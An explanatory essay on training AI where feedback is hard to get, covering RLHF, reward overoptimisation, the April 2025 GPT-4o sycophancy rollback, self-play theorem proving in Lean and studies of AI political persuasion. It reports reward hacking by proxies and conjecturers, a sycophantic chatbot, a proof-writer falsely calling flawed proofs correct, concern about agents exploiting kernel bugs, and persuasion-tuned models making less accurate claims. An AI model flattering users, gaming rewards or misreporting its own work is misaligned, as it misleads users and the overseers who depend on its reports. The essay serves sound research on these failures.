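In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to train models to summarize posts on the forum site Reddit. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, which took thousands of hours of paid work. The contractors agreed with the researchers on 77% of the pairs checked, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to the original posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. For the largest feedback-trained model, it was about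 65%, even after the researchers corrected for the greater length of its summaries.

The same experiments showed that ROUGE, an automatic metric, stopped being informative as the summaries got better. On pairs of summaries from models that had only imitated people, ROUGE matched people's preferences about 57% of the time. On pairs from the feedback-trained model, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with people 62% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their method could work for any task in which people can compare samples, and they listed dialogue first.

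Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended training on human feedback to almost anything that customers asked of OpenAI's models. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good responses written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each of many other prompts. This used their time efficiently, since ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the language model to score well on it, which produced InstructGPT.

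The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. In a test that divided the contractors into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of a group they had not seen 69.6% of the time. So a reward model was about as good as another contractor at predicting a contractor's choice. A model that always predicted the majority view would do better. If every pair were equally hard, agreement of 72.6% would mean that each contractor sided with the majority about 84% of the time, so such a model would be right that often.

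A score that is wrong about so many individual pairs can still train a model well, because much of the disagreement is noise, which tends to cancel out over many comparisons. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given some worked examples. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT about as strongly, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of particular raters. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have used only information in the prompt.

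Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, of the kind researchers favour because a program can mark the answers. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. For these users, training with an imperfect score on the tasks they wanted most was more useful than training with a precise score on tasks they wanted less often.

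InstructGPT is weaker evidence about conversation itself. Only 8.4% of the prompts were chat, and each training episode consisted of one prompt and one response, so training did not reward the model for how a long exchange turned out. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later in 2022, used the same general method for conversation, and by April 2025 about 500 million people were using it every week. The lack of a written metric had not prevented developers from training a chatbot that people wanted to talk to.

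### Pushing a proxy too far

A reward model is reliable only for outputs that resemble those it learned from, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

total reward = r(reply) − β × ln(probability now / probability before)

"Before" refers to the model at the start of reinforcement learning, and β sets how strict the penalty is. If training has made a reply a hundred times as likely, the penalty is about 4.6β. The researchers varied β to produce models that optimised the reward model's score to different degrees, then asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less and less while the predicted score kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

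Measuring this precisely takes so many human judgements that it is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised against these proxies while tracking the gold score. One method was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n replies and the one that the proxy scores highest is kept.

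They measured how far optimisation had moved the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new and old probabilities. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score under best-of-n follows this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty). The true score rises to a peak at d = α/(2β), then falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. Choosing from more replies than that lowers the true score, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

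Random error explains only part of this. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus noise, both follow a bell curve, and the noise varies as much as the quality does. A reply that scores 2 points above average will then be only 1 point better on average, because part of its high score is likely to be luck. The gains would be smaller than the scores suggest, but true quality would never fall. Since it did fall, the proxy's errors do not follow this pattern, probably because hard optimisation finds unusual replies that the proxy badly overrates.

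Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

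σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among possible replies, K is the divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the part with M is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the comparisons contain no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of N random draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 ln N) above average, which grows extremely slowly. With a thousand relevant replies the limit is about 3.7σ, and with a million it is about 5.3σ. A thousand times as much feedback thus raises the limit by about 40%.

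Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The best gold scores closely followed the predicted curve. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxies, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its slow growth. The theory also assumes a set of comparisons chosen in advance, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept requesting new ones on the system's latest behaviour. It is not yet known whether that makes each comparison more useful, or whether the formula holds with human raters.

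### Karpathy's objection

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a dead end for hard problems. His post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, compares RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is easy to check and impossible to fake. Karpathy imagines training it instead on 100,000 human opinions about which of two board positions looks better. The resulting reward model would be a "vibe check" that might be wrong about who was winning, and the program would soon find positions that scored highly by accident. Similarly, a language model can start answering prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model gives that answer a high score. Karpathy concludes that developers have to stop training after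 a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

Karpathy also wrote in the post that real reinforcement learning on a language model had not been "convincingly achieved and demonstrated in an open domain, at scale". His reason was that it is so hard to find an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a vague question about a software installation, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python.

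Evidence at the time supported the point about gaming. Stiennon and colleagues had seen it with human raters, and Gao and colleagues had measured it. The analogy with Go is less convincing for some of Karpathy's own examples. A joke that people reliably find funny is a good joke, so their opinion is much closer to the real goal than it is in Go, where a position is won or lost whatever anyone thinks of it. People had also already preferred summaries by Stiennon and colleagues' models to human-written ones, though the models were trained without any objective reward. Karpathy accepts that RLHF is useful overall, for the good reason that someone who would struggle to write a poem about paperclips can still pick the best of several.

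Whether the claim about the record was true depends on what counts as real reinforcement learning. InstructGPT seems to qualify, since it was trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on a wide range of customers' requests, but Karpathy excludes it because its reward only imitated raters' opinions. On that stricter definition, none of the work on summaries or instructions contradicts the claim. Karpathy also called an objective reward for such tasks "not in principle impossible", so the claim was not that such training cannot be done.

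In Lambert's timeline of the field, OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models arrived in 2024 and agents in 2025. Developers trained reasoning models heavily on problems with checkable answers. One of Karpathy's four examples is such a problem, because a program can run the Java and Python versions on the same inputs and compare the results. An installation problem is also partly checkable if the model can try its fix on a real machine. Jokes and summaries can't be tested this way, and their scores still come from people's opinions or from models and rubrics that stand in for those opinions.

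OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with many reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published guidelines, and whether users like them. This is reinforcement learning in an open domain at scale, but much of the reward still depends on opinion. Karpathy's claim about August 2024 therefore still holds under the strict definition, though the broader suggestion that open-ended work would have to wait for an objective reward has proved partly wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, he later placed his hopes in environments where models make decisions and get feedback on the results. The main obstacle is building enough good and varied environments.

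### The flattering update

OpenAI published its account because the training had just gone wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

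The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. These are the company's own explanations, and it hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons.

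This failure differs from the one that Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiments, the gold score was correct by definition, and the errors came from proxies that imitated it imperfectly, which a larger proxy or more comparisons would help with. But a reward model that predicted thumbs-up clicks perfectly would still reward flattery if users gave flattering replies a thumbs-up. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The score measured fairly well whether people enjoyed a reply, but was a poor measure of whether the reply was good for them.

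OpenAI had better information from some of its expert testers, who had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they hadn't identified flattery as the problem. The company had no launch test for flattery, and it released the model because the numbers looked good. After the rollback, OpenAI added such tests and said it would block future launches over this kind of behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trials with users looked good.

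## Theorem proving, 2020 to 2026

A chatbot's reply can please a user and still be bad for them, but a mathematical proof is either valid or it isn't, and a computer can check one written in a formal language. Mathematicians call the programs that do this proof assistants. In Lean, one such program, people write mathematics as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the steps before. The check takes no human judgement and, bugs aside, is never wrong, so the lack-of-feedback argument might seem not to apply to theorem proving.

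Theorem proving can lack feedback because Lean can only confirm a finished proof. A system that attempts a theorem a thousand times without completing a proof gets a thousand identical zeros, which don't show which attempt came closest. Researchers call this a sparse reward. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives an early example, in which two versions of a prover compete to prove the most theorems from a fixed set. With 100 theorems from an existing library, small improvements to the prover change the result. Adding Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, makes no difference, because it is so far from the other theorems that no small improvement brings a proof within reach. The prover would stop improving once it could prove the other 100. The paper proposes generating conjectures of intermediate difficulty, which is roughly what later worked.

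### The claim about naive reinforcement learning

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) named two obstacles to training a prover the way programs had learned to play Go. First, a prover has infinitely many possible next steps. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points on the board, but a proof step can contain any mathematical expression. A proof that some prime is larger than 1,000, for instance, can use 1,009, a number that doesn't appear in the theorem. Second, a prover has no opponent. A Go program that plays against a copy of itself always faces a player of its own strength, so it wins about half its games and gets useful feedback at every stage. The difficulty of a theorem doesn't adjust to the prover's ability in this way, so a theorem can be too hard for it.

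Polu and colleagues concluded that these differences "make a naive application of reinforcement learning to formal mathematics unlikely to succeed". Most of their paper describes a less naive method that worked, so they weren't predicting that AI would fail to learn theorem proving.

The 2022 system dealt with the infinite choice of steps by having a language model write them, an approach that Polu and Sutskever had introduced in 2020. The model was given the current goal, meaning what the proof still had to establish, and wrote a next step as text. It could write anything, but it had been trained on a lot of mathematics and gave most of its probability to steps that a mathematician might try. The program sampled eight steps for each goal and could explore up to 512 goals in one search. The model also estimated how short the rest of the proof was likely to be, because it had been trained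 on earlier searches to predict which goals led to short proofs, long proofs or none. The program used this estimate to choose which goal to try next, so it had some guidance even before it completed a proof.

To keep improving the model, they repeated a cycle called expert iteration:

1. The model searches for a proof of every statement in a training set.
2. Lean checks the results, and the researchers keep the searches that succeeded.
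3. They retrain the model on those searches and start again.

At the start, the model proved 56.3% of the library theorems kept out of its training, with a single search for each. After eight rounds it proved 62.6%, and by then it had generated more than 90% of its training data.

Expert iteration still needs some statements that the model can already prove. Polu and colleagues made up for the missing opponent by supplying statements of many difficulties, without proofs. They tested this with a program that generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty, depending on how deeply it nested known inequalities inside one another. They also gave the model proofs of 100 easy inequalities to get it started. The model proved six of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level with retraining, and none without it, however often it tried. Nobody had given it a proof of that difficulty, so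 it had probably learned what it needed from the easier levels.

The system solved 36.6% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, when given 64 attempts at each, up from 33.6% before expert iteration. Polu and colleagues wrote that it could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps and was far from competitive with the best students.

### How an easier variant creates a signal

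Suppose a weak prover has to show that x² + y² + z² ≥ xy + yz + zx for all real numbers. A short proof adds the inequalities (x − y)² ≥ 0, (y − z)² ≥ 0 and (z − x)² ≥ 0, then halves the result. If the prover picks a helpful square one time in 100, and its three choices are independent, it has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the proof on each attempt. At eight attempts per round, the first success will take 125,000 rounds on average, and until then the prover has nothing to learn from.

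Suppose the prover now attempts an easier variant, x² + y² ≥ 2xy. This needs only one square, so an attempt succeeds one time in 100, and about one round in 13 produces a proof. Training on each proof makes the prover more likely to try a square. Once it does so half the time, its chance on the original problem is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight, and a round of eight attempts will produce at least one proof about two-thirds of the time. The prover improves this much without anyone showing it a proof or changing Lean's check.

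The variant helps because it needs the same trick as the original problem. A variant that needed a different trick would be just as easy to score but wouldn't help with the original.

### Models that propose statements

Polu and colleagues wrote 327 of their training statements by hand, which would be too slow for a much larger system. Rewards remain sparse even with a bigger fixed collection. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) used more than 20,000 processor-days to search for proofs of the problems in one large collection, and proved or disproved 17% of them.

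In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) added a conjecturer, a model that writes new statements for the prover to attempt. They trained it on its own earlier statements that the prover could only just prove. As the prover improves, such statements get harder, so the conjecturer keeps the difficulty close to the prover's ability, much as an equally strong opponent does in Go. Their prover proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier system that used expert iteration. It also solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems, although with 3,200 attempts at each.

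Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, the best-known system of this kind. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them and trained on every proof that Lean accepted. Including disproofs makes sense because mistranslated problems are often false, and disproving one still provides a training example. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof also generated variants of each contest problem and kept training on them until it solved the original. It solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants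 get two sessions of four and a half hours.

Lean can check a proof of a proposed statement, but not whether the statement was worth proving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that this matters in long training runs. Their prover made eight attempts at each statement, and they scored the conjecturer by the share s that succeeded:

difficulty reward = 1 − s, or 0 if no attempt succeeded or the statement was among the easiest 30%

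A statement that the prover solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves five times earns at most 0.375. Trained on this reward alone, the conjecturer learned to write long statements of the form "A or B or C". Such statements made up less than 10% of the target problems but eventually over 80% of the conjecturer's output. They were suitably difficult but nearly useless for learning to solve the target problems.

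To solve this, Bailey and colleagues multiplied the difficulty reward by a score from a third model, the guide, which rated how relevant and how cleanly written each statement was. They tested the system on 3,323 problems. Plain reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of these, and the full system solved almost 10% of those, though with twice as many attempts. The guide made only a modest difference. The researchers estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of all the problems with it and 65.5% without it. Still, even with a nearly perfect proof checker, training worked slightly better when a model also scored the statements. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to replace that score with a more direct measurement. It rewards a statement if training on it would change the prover in much the same direction as training on a verified proof of a related theorem.

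How far this process can go depends partly on how mathematics is laid out. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network, with a link between two theorems if every prover is about equally likely to prove either. The conjecturer moves from theorems the prover knows to their neighbours. Chen and Li assume that for any finite set of theorems A, and some fixed number κ,

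κ × (number of links leading out of A) ≥ (total number of links at each theorem in A, added up)

Chen and Li assume that no group of theorems is nearly cut off from the rest. Given this and some assumptions about how well provers generalise, they prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Nobody has shown that real mathematics is connected this well. The growth could also consist largely of trivial variants, which Chen and Li address with a separate measure of diversity.

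Polu and colleagues' claim about naive reinforcement learning therefore still stands. AlphaProof's success doesn't count against it, because AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and had a huge supply of problems of varying difficulty. Bailey and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either, because their model had already been trained extensively in Lean and solved many problems under plain reinforcement learning before progress stalled.

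### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose, which Lean cannot check. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's olympiad, earning 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The model had the same time limits as the contestants, worked without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in prose. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind then announced that a version of its Gemini model had also solved five problems in prose, and that the contest's coordinators had graded its proofs.

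Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the result (not the Jason Wei of verifier's law), wrote that proofs of several pages are hard to verify, so progress on them had required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. The announcement didn't explain what OpenAI had used instead.

A commenter on an internet forum objected that proofs are a poor example of something hard to verify, since anyone can in principle translate a proof into a formal language and run a checker on it. On this view, training might have produced something like an internal proof checker, and one could infer little from the result about tasks such as acting sensibly in the real world. Others replied that OpenAI meant only that proofs are much harder to verify than numerical answers, because experts can take hours to grade them.

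The objection seems wrong about feedback but right about how far the result generalises. If OpenAI didn't translate its model's proofs into Lean, the fact that they could be translated gave the model no feedback. But experts who read a proof carefully nearly always agree on whether it is valid, which makes it much easier to train a substitute to judge proofs in their place. The olympiad result is therefore good evidence about tasks that are slow to judge, but much weaker evidence about tasks on which experts still disagree after years of discussion.

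### Training a proof checker

Four months after OpenAI's announcement, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that reached the same olympiad score. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that rewarding correct final answers had worked well for numerical problems but was no use for proofs. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no numerical answer. Models trained on final answers also often accepted proofs with obvious errors.

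The researchers therefore trained a model to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof 0. The verifier, as they call the grading model, reads a proof, lists any problems it finds and gives a score of its own. Its reward was

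1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

so it earned 0.5 if it gave 0.5 to a proof that the expert had scored 0.

The verifier could earn this reward in full for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the reasons for it. Mathematicians therefore also scored a sample of the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the reports, as the meta-verifier judged it, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

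Finally, they trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier in the role that a reward model plays for a chatbot. The proof-writer also had to grade its own work, because an earlier version tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment 24%:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
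|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Accurate | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Claims the proof is correct | At most 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Accurate | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Claims the proof is correct | 0 |

Admitting a mistake always earns more than hiding it, but fixing the mistake earns more still.

As the proof-writer improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples to keep up. The researchers got these by running the verifier many times on each proof. If the verifier detects a subtle error on only one reading in ten, and the readings are independent, 64 readings have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. The meta-verifier then filtered out false alarms, which is easier than finding errors. A proof got a low score if enough reports of a flaw survived this filter, and a score of 1 if none did. The researchers discarded unclear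 cases or sent them to a person. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. More readings don't help, however, with an error that the verifier can't detect at all.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the criticisms to improve them, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Every proof the mathematicians accepted in full had passed all 64 of the model's checks. Unlike the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied, this verifier remained reliable under heavy optimisation, at least on contest problems.

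Another method doesn't need a grader at all. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from problems with a written proof. The model writes out some reasoning, and the program calculates how probable the written proof would be as a continuation. Training makes reasoning more likely if it raises that probability. The method, called JEPO, relies on a general inequality:

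ln(average probability of the proof) ≥ average of ln(probability of the proof)

Both averages are over the reasoning the model might write. The left side measures how well the model predicts the proof overall. It is hard to optimise directly, so JEPO raises the right side, which can never exceed the left. This is close to next-word prediction, except that the model writes out its reasoning first. On problems with checkable answers, JEPO did as well as training with verifiable rewards, and on proofs it made the model better at predicting proofs it hadn't seen. But predicting a known proof is only a proxy for being able to prove things, and a valid proof that used a different approach would get little credit.

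### The Riemann hypothesis

By October 2026, AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally", according to Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal mathematics in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long to referee in the usual way.

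A proof that Lean accepts may still prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives the example of a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and a, b and c could all be 0. In October OpenAI had released a large batch of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

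The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the library's statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof.

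Using several checkers had become more important that year because AI agents had found bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels in response. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, if standard set theory is consistent and the software that runs it has no bugs. Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Some people had worried that an AI might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

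Less than five years earlier, Polu and colleagues' system had struggled to chain three non-trivial steps. Sparse rewards clearly did not keep AI from reaching the research frontier in a field where results can be checked easily and reliably. It is less clear how much the check contributed. Claude had also learned from an enormous amount of written mathematics, Alpöge worked with it, and the certification establishes only that the proof is correct, not how Claude became able to find it.

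Explaining the proof to people is a separate task that Lean can't score. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) independently confirmed the proof and a 76,000-line version that Anthropic staff and Claude posted on 25 November. Rubinstein is also writing a readable account with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

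### Without a checker

Making up easier problems is particularly convenient in Lean because Lean can check a proof of any new statement. Bailey and colleagues point out that in most other fields, the conjecturer would also have to invent a way to score the answers. For a robot, it would have to come up with a goal, a simulated environment and a reward. They tested only formal mathematics, but suggest that an imperfect check may be enough elsewhere, since people learn from problems they set themselves even though they can't mark their own answers perfectly.

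*Test-Time Scaling with Weak Verifiers via Self-Play* reports some support for this from programming. In its method, a model sets itself practice problems related to a hard coding task and doesn't rely on a checker for the task itself. The method beat the alternatives at every checker quality the researchers tried, and its lead grew as the checker got worse. But programming problems have right answers, which may have helped the model's practice even when the checker was poor. The experiment doesn't show whether self-made problems would help with a task such as choosing a research question, where a model couldn't reliably tell whether its practice answers were good.

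## Persuasion, 2024 to 2026

Persuasion is a natural subject for the lack-of-feedback argument. Lean can check a proof without human input, but the only real test of a persuasive argument is whether it changes someone's mind, which depends on the listener as much as on the argument. Many people would rather AI didn't have this skill, so a mistaken belief that nobody can train it would be falsely reassuring.

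### Two versions of the claim

A commenter on an internet forum made a strong version of the argument about "superpersuasion", roughly the ability to talk people into things far better than any human can. The commenter thought AI had made no progress towards this since about GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, despite impressive progress on benchmarks. The reason seemed obvious to the commenter. Nobody can measure at scale how persuasive a particular reply was, so developers can't improve the skill in post-training, and it doesn't arise automatically from pretraining either. The commenter added that social media reach and similar numbers are no substitute for such a measurement.

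Another contributor to the forum made a more careful version of the argument, that current models get almost no practice at interacting with people. Developers train them on a great deal of text about people and on rewards derived from human preferences. This might teach a model to predict what people will do or believe, but not how to change it, much as someone can learn to predict tennis shots from television without being able to play one. To give a model practice, a developer would have to hire a lot of people or find a proxy, such as having the model persuade other AIs. The contributor guessed that good data would be extremely expensive and that no proxy would be especially good, and so expected even very advanced AI to have fairly poor social skills.

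The contributor allowed two exceptions. Greater general intelligence might bring social skills without much practice, and a system without social skills might still persuade people, for instance by knowing far more than they do.

The commenter called improvement through post-training impossible, so one clear case is enough to refute that claim. A persuasive AI would not by itself refute the contributor's careful version, because the AI might have become persuasive in a way the contributor allowed for.

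### A reward model for changed minds

The most direct test is to measure how far conversations change people's minds, then use the measurements to make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the average difference, in points, between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

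The researchers tried two ways of using earlier conversations to improve the models. They trained one model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to serve as a reward model, much like those that developers use for chatbots, except that it predicted changes in belief instead of preferences. At each turn, a persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one that the reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

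On open models, the reward model added 2.32 points. A small model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Imitation added 0.26 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. This fits a general weakness of imitation, which copies whole conversations without identifying which parts helped. A conversation may also have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade.

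A simple calculation shows what the choice among 12 replies can achieve. Suppose that the replies' true effects follow a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of σ points, and that the reward model's predictions correlate with the true effects at ρ. The best of 12 random draws is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so:

expected gain per reply = 1.63 × ρ × σ

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, for example, each choice gains about half a point, so even a weak predictor helps. But if the model writes 12 versions of the same answer, σ is close to zero and so is the gain.

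This may be why the method did much less for the leading commercial models. In the second experiment it had no measurable effect on them, and in the third, with 20 replies to choose from, it added 0.80 points. The combined estimate was 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to choose from. They also point out that the reward model only chose among replies written under the same instructions, so a version that could also choose between strategies would probably do better.

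These results partly support the sceptic. Imitation failed, and the gain on the best models was small. The method also selected replies without changing the model that wrote them, so it shows that the score was informative, but not how much a model could improve through reinforcement learning against that score. Tailoring arguments to individuals, which many people expect to be AI's great advantage, added less than half a point on average.

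Still, the strong claim has failed as written. The researchers measured persuasiveness in tens of thousands of conversations and used the measurements to make models more persuasive. The cost was not prohibitive either. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours. At £12 an hour, the rate the same group paid participants in a later study, that is roughly £100,000, before fees and the time spent on the questionnaires. This is a lot for a university department but very little for a leading AI company.

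Optimising for persuasion also made the models less accurate. On the open models, using the reward model lowered the share of claims that fact-checkers rated accurate, by 2.2 percentage points. Other changes that made models more persuasive reduced accuracy by more. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The score was not a poor proxy for persuasion, since it measured changed minds quite directly, but it did not measure truth.

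The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told a large open model to use fabricated information, and it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, persuasive models make more claims of every kind, and a model pushed to produce many facts gets more of them wrong.

### Against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people, which the 2025 experiments hadn't done. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, by text and weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers instructed the AI models to argue with information but did no training of their own.

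The strongest group of human persuaders consisted of 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had finished at the top of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. A third consisted of professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

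| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. The feedback was rather good by human standards, though eight hours is a short time to change a habit of many years.

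The researchers also checked whether the averages hid any exceptional individuals. None of their 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI average. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, which was 4 points below that average.

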